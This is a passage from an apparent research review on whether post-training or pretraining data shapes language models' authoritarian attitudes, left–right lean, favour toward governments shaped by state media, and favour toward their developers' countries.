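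Suppose the true share of authoritarian answers is p. The judges then flag 0.38p of all answers correctly and 0.03(1 − p) wrongly, so the observed share is 0.03 + 0.35p. Solving for p gives the correction that the team applied:

p = (observed − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the SFT version of Olmo, the published 42.9% implies that the judges flagged about 18% of the answers:

p = (0.18 − 0.03) / (0.38 − 0.03) = 0.15 / 0.35 ≈ 0.43

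The base model's corrected rate of 24.8% corresponds to about 11.7% flagged. Dividing by 0.35 almost triples every difference, so a raw difference of 6 points between the two versions becomes 18 points after correction.

The correction is also sensitive to the TPR. If the judges caught 50% of authoritarian answers, the same 18% flagged would imply a true rate of 32%. If they caught only 20%, it would imply 88%. The team estimated the TPR from 200 answers that it labelled by hand, half of which a preliminary judge had flagged as authoritarian. Unflagged answers were far more common in the full set, so each of the 100 in the sample represented many others. A few authoritarian answers among those 100 can therefore change the estimate considerably.

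The team accepted such a low true positive rate to keep false alarms low. Of the judges used alone, Falcon H1R 7B caught the most authoritarian answers (61%), but it also wrongly flagged 12% of the other answers. When authoritarian answers are rare, false alarms at that rate could outnumber the real cases.

It may still be possible to rank the stages even though their intervals overlap. A mistake in the TPR would push all four estimates in the same direction, so the SFT version could still be more authoritarian than the base model even if both figures are wrong. This holds only if the judges make the same mistakes on both models' writing, which is uncertain because they could not assign a position to about 25% of the base model's open answers, compared with 3% of the SFT version's.

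Missing answers are a bigger problem in the vignettes, where the base model gave no usable choice 81% of the time. Its score of 33.4% comes from roughly 225 answers out of 1,200, which may not be typical, and the score's interval includes the 40% expected from random choices. The tuned versions answered at least 93% of the vignettes and scored well below 40%, so they clearly preferred the less authoritarian options. The base model gave too few answers to tell whether it had the same preference.

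On the realistic requests, the base and tuned models differ by only a few flagged texts. The judge catches 58% of authoritarian responses and makes almost no false alarms, so the published rates imply about 15 flagged texts in 1,000 for the base model and seven to nine for the tuned versions. The judge is also told to treat unclear text as non-authoritarian. If the base model sometimes went off topic instead of writing what the prompt requested, its rate would understate its authoritarian attitudes.

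People found these judgments difficult too. In a pilot round, the two researchers who labelled the realistic texts agreed poorly on each component (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They then refined the instructions and raised the threshold for calling a text authoritarian. The higher threshold partly explains the low published rates.

### What one small model can establish

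Einwiller and colleagues did not find a strong effect of instruction tuning on authoritarianism. They add that a comparison within one model family cannot support broad claims about other models.

Their conclusion describes the results fairly, but the tests could easily have missed a strong effect. In the vignettes, the base model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 53%, and the final model's is about 25%, so tuning might have halved the rate or raised it by more than half. The realistic requests give somewhat better evidence, because both rates are low and even the top of the base model's interval is only 5.2%. If this base model was actually responding to the requests, it is unlikely that it often wrote authoritarian text that tuning then suppressed.

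The component scores suggest a change that the totals don't show. In open answers, the estimated rate of aggression fell from 12% in the base model to zero in the final model, while conventionalism rose from 29% to 51%. A polite, conventional assistant might well answer this way, so the pattern fits the idea that post-training selects a character from those the base model can produce. But the intervals overlap widely, and the base model's interval for conventionalism runs from 0% to 86%. Hand-labelling more answers would be the easiest way to find out whether the shift is real.

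Model size may matter more than tuning, at least for scores on closed items. Olmo 3.1 32B, a larger tuned model from the same developer, gave authoritarian answers to 31.4% of these items, compared with 52.9% for the final 7B model. That difference is more than twice the change from the 7B base model to its final version. On realistic requests, the two finished models were almost identical, at 1.2% and 1.4%. A small model may handle questionnaires badly, in which case comparing the 32B model across its training stages would be more informative.

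Olmo's results also depend on its post-training recipe. The finished models in AuAu range from 15% to 79% on open answers, and the Olmo comparison doesn't show which stage of training produced those differences between developers. Fine-tuning a model on answers about obedience, policing or public order could change it much more than post-training changed Olmo.

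## How far does post-training move models on left–right questions?

Left–right evidence is useful here because researchers have compared far more models on it than on attitudes to authority. Einwiller and colleagues followed one small model through its training stages, while the studies below compare nearly 20 base models, from six developers, with their tuned versions. A model's left–right position differs from its attitude to authority, though, since a socialist can want a one-party state and a conservative can want courts that restrain the police.

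Researchers suspected early on that human feedback shifts models' opinions. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) cites a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues in which reinforcement learning made a model's political views more extreme. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 US opinion-poll questions with those of 60 demographic groups. After models were tuned on human feedback, the groups they most resembled were more liberal, educated and wealthy. One tuned model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

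### How far tuned models move to the left

Aldahoul and colleagues measured the largest shifts. They gave both versions of three models 46 policy questions from a 2022 US voter survey and 46 from its 2024 edition. They then placed the models on a scale built from the voters' answers with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of answers that varies most across respondents. On the 2022 scale, strong Democrats average −3.06 and strong Republicans about +4.2.

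All three tuned models scored around −2.75 on the 2022 questions, close to the strong Democrats. Qwen 2.5 7B had moved 3.4 points to reach that score, nearly half the distance between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. Falcon 3 had moved 2.9 points and Llama 3.1 70B had moved 1.0. On the 2024 questions, the three models' shifts were 3.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points, respectively.

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training either introduced the partisan lean or substantially amplified it. Amplification is the better description for Llama, at least in 2022, because its base version already scored −1.73, between the scores of weak and strong Democrats. The base versions of Qwen and Falcon scored near the centre, which could mean that they had no lean or tended to support proposals from both sides.

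In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer questions in their own words about Biden's and Trump's policies on 45 topics. They replaced the candidates' names with letters and scored the tone of each answer with a program that looks up positive and negative words. The table shows how much more positive the answers about Biden's policies were than those about Trump's, averaged over three models (Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8×7B and Qwen 1.5 72B).

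| Question about the policies | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| What are they? | 0.127 | 0.184 |
| What are their positive effects? | 0.070 | 0.159 |
| What are their negative effects? | 0.012 | 0.117 |

All three gaps grew significantly with post-training, but the base models already showed about two-thirds of the final gap on the neutral questions. Some of the base models' gap may come from subject matter, since a word-counting program will give a lower score to any text about crime or bans, whoever wrote it. The growth on the third question may partly reflect refusals. The 18 tuned models in the study refused 35.6% of the questions about harm from Biden's policies, against 16.9% for Trump's. A refusal lists no harms, so it will usually sound less negative than an answer.

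The same study included a mock election in which each model voted 100 times. The tuned versions of these three models chose Biden every time. Among the base models, Qwen did too, while Llama chose Biden 85 times and Mixtral 47 times. All 15 of Llama's votes for Trump came when Trump's name was listed first, so they seem to be an effect of name order. Mixtral's near-even split could mean that it had no preference between the candidates, or that who they were had little effect on its answers.

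Faulborn and colleagues found a leftward shift in all three open model families they tested: Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. The base models scored close to zero overall, and the tuned versions scored clearly to the left of them. This pattern held across different ways of asking the questions, and model size made little difference. Even the most left-leaning model they tested was only about halfway to the left end of the scale.

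Base models may score near the centre partly because they are tested with questionnaires. Rozado's earlier tests of base models were inconclusive, and *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) added three methods that don't need a model to pick an answer. The first counts phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress use unusually often, such as "gun violence" or "balanced budget". The second has another model judge whether policy recommendations lean left or right, and the third scores the tone of text about 290 public figures. Base models leaned slightly left on all three, but scored near the centre on questionnaires.

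Rozado cautions that base models often write incoherently, which adds noise and makes any lean look smaller than it is. He also cautions that phrases typical of Democrats may be more common in everyday English, which would make ordinary text look left-leaning. Every base model still had a lower overall bias score than the least biased tuned model, so the gap between base and tuned models is not limited to questionnaires.

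### The lean in the training data

If pretraining gives a model a political leaning, the pretraining text should have one too. Ceron and colleagues sampled documents from each stage of Olmo 3's training data, excluding the code and mathematics subsets, and had two language models label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Olmo 3 training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
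|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Political text is rarer in the post-training data than in the pretraining data, but it leans further left. The true imbalance may be larger at every stage, because in a check on news articles the labelling models correctly labelled 59% of left-leaning texts and 75% of right-leaning ones. Pretraining data for models other than Olmo also leans left. The web text used for Falcon 2 has 2.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, and the collection used for Pythia, an older open model, has 2.6.

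The figures for preference tuning are harder to interpret than the others, because if both answers in a pair lean left, they add to the count of left-leaning text but may teach the model nothing about politics.

Ceron and colleagues also measured positions on eight policy areas, such as welfare, migration and the environment. In each area they counted the documents that supported and opposed a policy, and compared the balance with the models' answers to the study's 239 statements. Olmo 3's stances had the same direction at every stage of training and differed only in strength. The base model's stance was too weak to be statistically significant in two of the eight areas. The SFT data had a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining data in five areas, and the DPO data did in three.

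The models' stances correlated strongly with their training data, at 0.92 for the base model and its pretraining data, 0.96 for the SFT version and the SFT data, and 0.93 for the DPO version and its data. Ceron and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already matches its data after pretraining.

These correlations are weaker evidence for pretraining than they look. A correlation ignores scale, so post-training could double the strength of every stance a model takes without changing it. The four pretraining collections in the study also correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, and the post-training data lean in the same directions, so a tuned model would probably match the pretraining data well whichever stage had shaped it. Each correlation also rests on only eight policy areas, and the confidence interval for the one between the base model and the midtraining data runs from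 0.59 to 0.98.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), by contrast, found no significant correlation between tuned models' positions on US Supreme Court cases and the political lean of their post-training data. It also cites earlier work suggesting that post-training shifts opinions only a little, which is hard to reconcile with how far Qwen moved on the voter surveys.

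### Which parties' texts a model predicts well

Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, avoid questions altogether. They measure how well a model predicts what politicians have written or said, which works equally well for base and tuned models. Their measure is perplexity. For a text t of L tokens to which the model gives probability P(t),

perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) · log₂ P(t))

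A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Lower values mean better prediction.

The study tested five base models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 families, along with their tuned versions, on party programmes and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages. One dataset contains speeches from the European Parliament, translated sentence by sentence into 21 languages. The table gives Llama 3.1 70B's perplexity for five of that dataset's eight groups.

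| Group | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 17.7 | 20.4 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 17.8 | 20.4 |
| Radical left | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| Greens | 21.0 | 24.4 |
| Members outside any group, including the far right | 21.7 | 25.2 |

Post-training raised perplexity on each group's speeches by about 15%, so the groups' ranking by perplexity stayed almost the same. Across the eight groups, the base and tuned versions' perplexities correlate at 0.97 to 0.99, depending on the model family. The worse a base model predicted a group's speeches, the worse its tuned version tended to translate them. Lerner and Yvon conclude that how fairly models treat political parties comes from pretraining and that post-training hardly affects it.

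But these differences in fairness don't amount to a left–right lean, since the two large mainstream groups do best and the Greens do worse than the radical left. In a separate comparison of party programmes in ten languages, social democrats usually came first and nationalists last. Models may simply have been trained on more text that resembles the mainstream parties' speeches, and the study could not rule out that the test speeches themselves were in the training data.

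A model can also predict a speech well without agreeing with it. It could be equally good at continuing a socialist's speech and a nationalist's, and still side with the socialist whenever it answers as an assistant. Lerner and Yvon's results are therefore compatible with the leftward shifts. They suggest that post-training barely changes how well a model can imitate different politicians, while the surveys suggest that it changes the assistant's answers. We would expect this combination under the "selected" explanation, although installed opinions could also produce it.

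### Direction, consistency and neutrality

A single left–right score can change because the model switches sides on some questions, gives the same answers more consistently, or gives more or fewer neutral answers.

Suppose a base model favours the left-wing answer on 70 of 100 questions and the right-wing answer on 30, but gives its favoured answer only 60% of the time. Over many runs, 54% of its answers are left-wing and 46% are right-wing, a net lean of 8 points. If post-training raises the 60% to 95% without changing which answer the model favours on any question, the net lean grows to 36 points. If the model then learns to answer neutrally 22% of the time, regardless of which side it favours on a question, the lean falls to about 28 points.

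Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, provide figures for the second and third effects. They showed models posts by politicians from 23 countries and asked for a stance on each post, wording the question five ways. The models could choose support, oppose, neutral or not sure. The table shows how often three models chose neutral and how consistent their answers were across the five wordings.

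| Model | Neutral answers, base → tuned | Agreement, all answers | Agreement without "neutral" and "not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% → 22.1% | 60.8% → 49.5% | 67.8% → 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 11.4% | 56.9% → 61.7% | 70.1% → 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5.1% → 16.2% | 56.5% → 54.2% | 63.0% → 70.3% |

Neutral answers rose in all three models. The tuned Gemma often switched between taking a side and staying neutral, which sharply lowered its measured consistency, but it contradicted itself no more often than the base model did. Nearly all of the drop disappears when neutral and unsure answers are left out. Qwen became more consistent on the same measure. Osman and colleagues suggest that developers may be training for neutrality. But the base version of Llama never chose "neutral", so part of the rise in neutral answers may come from models learning to use every option they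 are given.

A model may keep a political lean even when its answers become more neutral. Tam found that partisan structure remained inside a tuned Llama model after its text had become balanced.

More frequent neutral answers can't explain the leftward shifts. Faulborn and colleagues divide by the number of relevant answers, including neutral ones. Answering neutrally more often therefore moves a model's score towards zero, but their tuned models' scores moved away from zero.

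Greater consistency probably explains part of the shift. In Santurkar and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's base model davinci was almost equally similar to liberals (0.774, where 1 is a perfect match) and conservatives (0.773). The tuned model text-davinci-003 was less similar to both groups, at 0.721 for liberals and 0.683 for conservatives. Similarity to both groups can fall when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, because real groups are divided, and even liberals do not approve of any president at a rate of 99%.

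Aldahoul and colleagues also report that post-training made models' positions more consistent. But their variance measure falls whenever a model moves from an even mix of answers towards one side, so the reported gain in consistency largely reflects the same leftward shift.

It is harder to tell whether post-training changes the direction of a model's lean. When a base model had a measurable lean, it was usually in the same direction as the tuned model's. This was true of Olmo 3, of Llama 3.1 70B on the 2022 survey, and of the tone of answers about Biden and Trump. In these cases post-training strengthened the existing lean. Qwen 2.5 7B is the best candidate for a real change of direction, since its 2022 figures imply a base score of about +0.6, slightly right of centre. But a score that small could also come from agreeing with slightly more conservative proposals than liberal ones.

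Developers may strengthen models' left lean without meaning to. The SFT data for Olmo 3 lean further left than its pretraining data, and preference tuning could have a similar effect. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested open-source reward models, which are used in RLHF to predict which answers people will prefer. These models scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones.

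### What carries over to attitudes to authority

These results don't support the claim that post-training makes models less authoritarian by moving them left. Olmo 3 7B is the best test because researchers have measured both its left–right stances and its authoritarianism. Its stances on most left–right policies were clear and kept their direction through post-training, but on law and order Ceron and colleagues found only a very weak stance at every stage. AuAu likewise found no clear change in how often the model wrote authoritarian text.

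The law-and-order result also suggests that a model's attitudes can't always be inferred directly from its training data. The DPO data leaned more clearly to one side on law and order than almost all the other datasets, but the model trained on it did not take a similarly clear position. Labeling errors may partly explain the mismatch, because the classifier that judged the documents was only 69% precise on law and order, lower than on any other policy area.

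An average across topics can hide a model's conservative position on policing. Aldahoul and colleagues found that Mistral Large, a tuned model, took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on the police.

Some left–right scales include questions about authority. Faulborn and colleagues, for example, count a model's response to a statement about strong leaders who can ignore parliament and elections towards its left–right score, although left-wing and right-wing authoritarians might both agree with the statement. Part of the shift they measured could therefore be a change in attitudes to authority. Checking this would require scoring such statements separately for the base and tuned models.

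Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) provide a little evidence on how post-training affects what models say about parties and the use of force. In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, they asked Llama 2 70B to place the US parties on a scale for dealing with riots, from 1 (tackle poverty and unemployment) to 7 (use all available force). The base model put Republicans at 2 on average and the tuned model put them at 4.35, while Republicans' own average was 3.8. The base model's answers varied widely. Across all ten topics, the two versions gave the same answer 40% of the time. These results measure how the model sees a party, which can change while the model's own view of force stays the same.

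The preference for Biden is unlikely to have been deference to a sitting president. When Osman and colleagues tested models in 2026, with the Republicans in power, most models still favoured posts by Democrats. The lean seems to depend on the party and its policies rather than on who holds office.

The distinction between direction, consistency and neutrality does carry over, because it concerns how tests work. AuAu's closed questionnaires count a neutral answer as non-authoritarian, so a model that learns to stay neutral will look less authoritarian without rejecting authoritarian views. Greater consistency can make a model look more authoritarian. Olmo's final model repeated its answers far more often than the base model did, so a weak tendency to agree could have become a strong one. Researchers who compare authoritarian response rates before and after post-training therefore need to report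 neutral answers separately and check whether the model changed sides on individual statements.

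## Can pretraining data make a model favour a government?

Comparing base and tuned models shows what post-training changes, but not how different pretraining text would have changed a model's answers. To test that, researchers have to vary the pretraining text and keep the post-training the same. An early study, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023), continued the pretraining of small language models on partisan text. This shifted the models' positions on an economic axis and on a social axis running from libertarian to authoritarian. The leanings carried over into hate-speech and misinformation detectors built on such models.

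The scores are hard to interpret because Kamal and colleagues later found that politically neutral text can shift a model's position on the same two axes. The models also weren't assistants, so the experiment didn't show whether a shift made in pretraining would survive post-training.

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) examines whether pretraining data can make a model favour a government. It combines six studies: five concern China, and the last compares 37 other countries.

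### How state news gets into training data

The team uses "state-coordinated media" for news that a state has scripted or selected for distribution. They had two collections of it from China. One holds 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and the other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

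They searched for this material in CulturaX, a public training dataset made from web pages, which includes about 189 million documents in Chinese. To compare a web page with a state article, they counted the five-word sequences that both contain. If no sequence repeats, the similarity is

similarity = k / √(a · b)

where a and b are the numbers of sequences in the two texts and k is the number they share. The team called any pair above 0.2 a match. Two texts of equal length therefore match if they share a fifth of their sequences. If the web page is four times as long as the article, it has to contain 40% of the article's sequences. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above the threshold and judged that 86% and 95% of them, respectively, involved copying, either from each other or from a common source.

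Over 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched state-coordinated articles. The same method matched Chinese Wikipedia's text in 0.13% of documents, so state-coordinated text was about 12 times as common. Pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site make up only 0.04%, but that figure leaves out copies on other sites.

The share is much higher among documents that mention particular Chinese leaders or political institutions, where between 3.3% and 24.0% matched. Documents about football or the weather matched at around the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Most of the rest seem to repeat official phrasing, often alongside unrelated content, so a developer who blocked those sites would still train on most of this language.

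Companies keep the training data of their commercial models secret, so the team looked for traces of it in what those models can recite. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase, and checked whether it produced a near copy of the rest. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, which was at least as high as their rate for the other phrases. Newer models complete considerably more.

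The models' recitations of state phrases are good evidence that they had read this language in training, because these phrases were harder to guess from their openings than ordinary ones. In a sample of CulturaX, about 6% of the state phrases had only one possible ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary phrases. However, a model can know a slogan by heart and still criticise the government that wrote it.

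### Adding state news to a model's pretraining

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues ran an experiment on the base version of Llama 2 13B. Meta had trained it on very little Chinese, so it had probably read almost no Chinese state media. The team continued its pretraining separately on three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles;
- news from the same state-controlled press that the government had not scripted, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length;
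- web documents from CulturaX, matched by length, after removing any that resembled state-coordinated media.

The team trained each version on 64,000 documents and saved a copy after every 6,400. To save computing power, they trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They then fine-tuned every copy on the same 6,706 example instructions and answers, nearly all in English, so that it could answer questions. They fine-tuned the original Llama 2 in the same way for comparison.

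Finally, all the models answered 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, compared each new model's answers with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to China each time. If the extra pretraining had made no difference, GPT-4o would have chosen the new model's answer about 50% of the time. After extra pretraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, it chose the new model's answer almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

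The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" show how large the change could be:

| Extra pretraining text | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Web documents | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, the system is a hybrid |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democracy |

Some questions separated the models less clearly. When asked whether local elections in China are fair, the original model answered that they were to a certain extent. The model trained on web documents called them fair without reservation and described China as having a multi-party system. The one trained on unscripted state news also called them fair, but then listed problems, including that candidates need government approval. Single answers are therefore weak evidence, and the result depends on the pattern across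 all 144 questions.

The model trained on the web documents also became more favourable to the government, so some of the shift comes from training on more Chinese text of any kind, but the scripted news had a larger effect. The comparison with unscripted news helps to rule out the possibility that any Chinese newspaper coverage of the same subjects would have done as much. However, the subjects were matched only by categories as broad as "local politics", so the scripted articles may still have dealt more often with leaders and party meetings. Both kinds of news also came from a controlled press, so the comparison measures the effect of scripting rather than the whole effect of state control, which is probably larger.

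Answers to questions about other countries changed much less. The shift also appeared when the team asked questions in other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese training text, and weaker in English. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions.

These models became more favourable towards a government, but not necessarily more authoritarian. The model trained on scripted news defended China by calling it a democracy, so it still treated democracy as the standard. It might have rejected authoritarian statements on a questionnaire as firmly as before, but the team did not test this.

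### Would the effect survive other post-training?

Changing only the pretraining text changed the model's answers, so pretraining can supply a favourable attitude towards governments. If post-training alone installed that attitude, the answers should have stayed much the same. The result fits inheritance. It also fits selection, because thousands of official articles make an official voice more available to the assistant.

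But the post-training in this experiment was light and had nothing to do with Chinese politics. It used fewer than 7,000 examples and no preference tuning, whereas the Olmo 3 recipe has 2.1 million examples in supervised fine-tuning alone. The effect survived this training, but that doesn't show it would survive a few thousand examples of balanced or critical answers about the Chinese government, or preference tuning that penalised official slogans.

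The effect may be fragile. When the team translated the instruction examples into Chinese, the favourable shift became smaller, even though the examples were no more political than before. Post-training in the language of the questions may weaken what the model learned from the articles. Bladon and Bent's comparison of seven model families also suggests that post-training can change how unevenly a model treats different countries.

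A referee for Nature objected that the experiment was unlike commercial training. The referee argued that companies mix state news with neutral and critical text, while the text in this experiment was nearly all propaganda, so the model's shift was to be expected. Waight and colleagues replied that state-coordinated text is not a small fraction of what CulturaX contains about leaders and institutions. They added that instruction tuning came after the training on the articles, and that they had used other corpora for comparison.

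The point about leaders and institutions is a good one, though even there most documents did not match. The comparison corpora don't resolve the objection about mixing, because each version of the model was trained on only one of them. No version was trained on scripted news diluted with independent reporting, which would have been the closest test of what happens in a commercial model.

The order of training is also a problem because models are influenced more by recent text than by older text, as the team acknowledges in its summary for general readers, Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. The first 6,400 articles came to at most 3.3 million tokens, less than a millionth of Olmo 3's pretraining data, and they had such a large effect partly because they came at the end. The same articles scattered through trillions of tokens would probably do much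 less, so we can't infer from the 6,400 figure how much state news it would take to sway a commercial model. The team accepts that the experiment is only suggestive about commercial models and relies on audits to connect its results to them.

### Asking commercial models in two languages

If Chinese-language state media shapes what a model writes in Chinese, the model should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues first tested this on GPT-3.5, using a preregistered design. They asked the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which answer was originally in Chinese.

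The assistants judged the originally Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time on average, close to chance, but they tended to choose the Chinese answer on some of these questions and the English one on others.

A language model judged the Chinese-language answers about China more favourable in most comparisons, from 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese. Chinese state media often defends friendly governments, so it could explain this too, but the audit can't establish that.

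The team then repeated the test with real questions from people. They took 822 prompts about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again favoured China more in Chinese.

Unlike the experimental Llama, these models had gone through their companies' full post-training. In their replies to the referee, the authors argue that this makes the language gap informative. Companies presumably don't train their models to support authoritarian governments, and post-training in one language can carry over to others, so it might have removed the gap, but it evidently didn't. However, outsiders don't know whether any of that training dealt with Chinese politics, let alone in Chinese. The gap shows that ordinary commercial post-training leaves a difference between languages, but it is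 little evidence of what targeted training could do.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

China might be a special case, so the sixth study tests for the same pattern in 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Most text in Vietnamese, for example, comes from Vietnam, so the Vietnamese government has more influence over it than any one government has over text in Spanish. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in English and in the local language, and compared the answers with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

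The answer in the local language was more often the more favourable one in countries with less press freedom. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or those in the local language were slightly less so. The pattern was clear for questions about institutions and the country as a whole, but weak for questions about individual leaders, especially with Claude models, which often avoid judging politicians.

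These models were out of date by the time the paper appeared, so it also reports the same comparison on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With China added as a reference point, the correlation between press freedom and favour in the local language was −0.89. Press freedom therefore predicts the language gap well, though the correlation does not measure the gap's size. Averaging about 135 questions per country also strengthens the correlation by removing much of the noise.

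The team also slightly changed how it handled refusals. The new test, described in *Cross-National Audit*, dropped every question that a model refused in either language, whereas the original study sent refusals to the judge. This matters little for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of the questions. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused 33.6%, so its results leave out a third of the questions, perhaps the most sensitive ones.

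### Is it the state media or the language?

The audits compare existing languages, and press freedom is not randomly assigned to countries, so other differences between the languages could produce the same pattern.

Some languages may simply favour politer or more positive answers. This was tested by asking about the United States and China in the 37 languages. Answers about the United States did not generally become more favourable as press freedom fell, which is hard to explain if the language itself makes all answers more positive. Answers about China did become somewhat more favourable in the languages of the least free countries.

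The team also repeated the comparison with Spanish or Chinese in place of English, because the English answers could be the unusual ones. A model that described Vietnam neutrally in Vietnamese and harshly in English could show the same difference as one that praised Vietnam in Vietnamese and described it neutrally in English. The pattern remained with both replacement languages, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese.

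A model's weaker command of some languages may also play a small part, since a model that writes Turkmen poorly might give bland, uncritical answers. It probably isn't the main explanation, because Icelandic and Estonian have few speakers and come from countries with a free press, while Hindi and Vietnamese have far more speakers and come from countries in the index's lowest category. India's low rating also makes Samway and colleagues' Hindi result weaker evidence against explanations based on controlled media than it appeared, although accepting limits on rights is a different attitude from favouring a government.

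It is harder to separate the effect of state media from that of everything else people write under a controlled press. Citizens may be patriotic or cautious, or censors may remove their criticism. Each of these makes the available text more favourable to the government, even without scripted articles. The paper reasonably counts censorship as part of state control, but sincere patriotism is not state control, and the audits can't separate their contributions. The Llama experiment shows that scripted news has an effect of its own, but not how much of the gap in commercial models comes from it.

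Waight and colleagues concede that none of the six studies is decisive and that each has other possible explanations. They argue that state control of the media explains all six together better than any rival explanation does. In Good Authority, they note that they have no evidence that governments set out to influence language models. On their account, governments wrote for their own citizens, and developers later collected the text.

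The argument that pretraining data contributes to the gap is persuasive, but post-training may also contribute if its effects are weaker outside English. The model would then learn the favourable answers in pretraining, and post-training would suppress them more in English than in the other language. Testing this would require comparing the base and tuned versions of the same commercial model in both languages, but the companies have not released the base versions.

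## Does post-training make models favour their developer's country?

Bladon and Bent concluded that base models have almost no preference between countries and that post-training creates one, usually for the developer's own country or region. They compared seven base models with the same developers' tuned versions of them, asking every model to take sides in disputes between countries. Waight and colleagues, by contrast, changed the pretraining text and kept the post-training the same.

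Three of the seven families come from Western developers (Meta and Google in the United States, Mistral AI in France) and four from Chinese ones (Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI). All the models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

### Scoring one dispute

Each of the 79 disputes is a short story with two blanks for country names. Bladon and Bent filled the blanks with each of the 28 possible pairs from eight countries (Australia, Canada, China, France, Indonesia, Japan, the United States and Venezuela). They presented the stories in English, French and Chinese.

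In the airspace dispute, country B shoots down a military aircraft from country A. A blames a navigation error, while B says the incursion was deliberate. The invented numbers below show how a model's answers become a score for how much it favours China.

1. China is country A and the United States is country B. The question is which country acted more justifiably. The model's log-odds for A over B are −0.4, so China scores −0.4.
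2. The countries swap places, so China now shoots down an American aircraft. The log-odds for A over B are −2.0. China is B this time, so it scores +2.0.
3. The average is +0.8, or odds of about 2.2 to 1 in China's favour.
4. The question changes to which country acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should now tend to name the United States, which gives China a negative score, such as −0.7.

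The model leaned towards B in both of the first two steps, either because B was the second option or because B was defending its airspace. The average cancels both effects.

The study counted only the 31 disputes in which the sign reversed between the two questions in at least 70% of model-language combinations. This filter could exaggerate the results, because it keeps the disputes on which the same models show clear preferences. But raising the threshold to 90%, which leaves 18 disputes, increases the largest score in the study only from +2.91 to +3.05.

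A model's final score is its average over the 31 disputes and the seven country pairs that include China.

### What changed between base and tuned models

The table shows favour towards China, in log-odds, for English prompts. The last column comes from a separate check in which the tuned models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing.

| Model | Developer | Change from base to tuned | Tuned, immediate choice | Tuned, after reasoning |
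|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI (France) | −2.04 | −2.77 | −3.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta (US) | about −0.75 | −0.96 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 4 8B | Google (US) | about −0.75 | −1.01 | −4.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba (China) | +3.06 | +2.91 | +0.84 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu (China) | +1.36 | −0.10 | −2.47 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan (China) | +0.42 | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI (China) | −0.25 | −0.72 | −0.38 |

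All three Western families moved against China, and three of the four Chinese families moved towards it. Yi was the exception.

Qwen changed most. Its base version scored −0.15, not significantly different from zero, and its tuned version scored +2.91. The odds of choosing China therefore rose about 21-fold (e^(2.91 + 0.15) ≈ 21). Bladon and Bent call this an 18-fold shift, but that figure is the tuned model's odds (e^2.91 ≈ 18), not the change from the base version.

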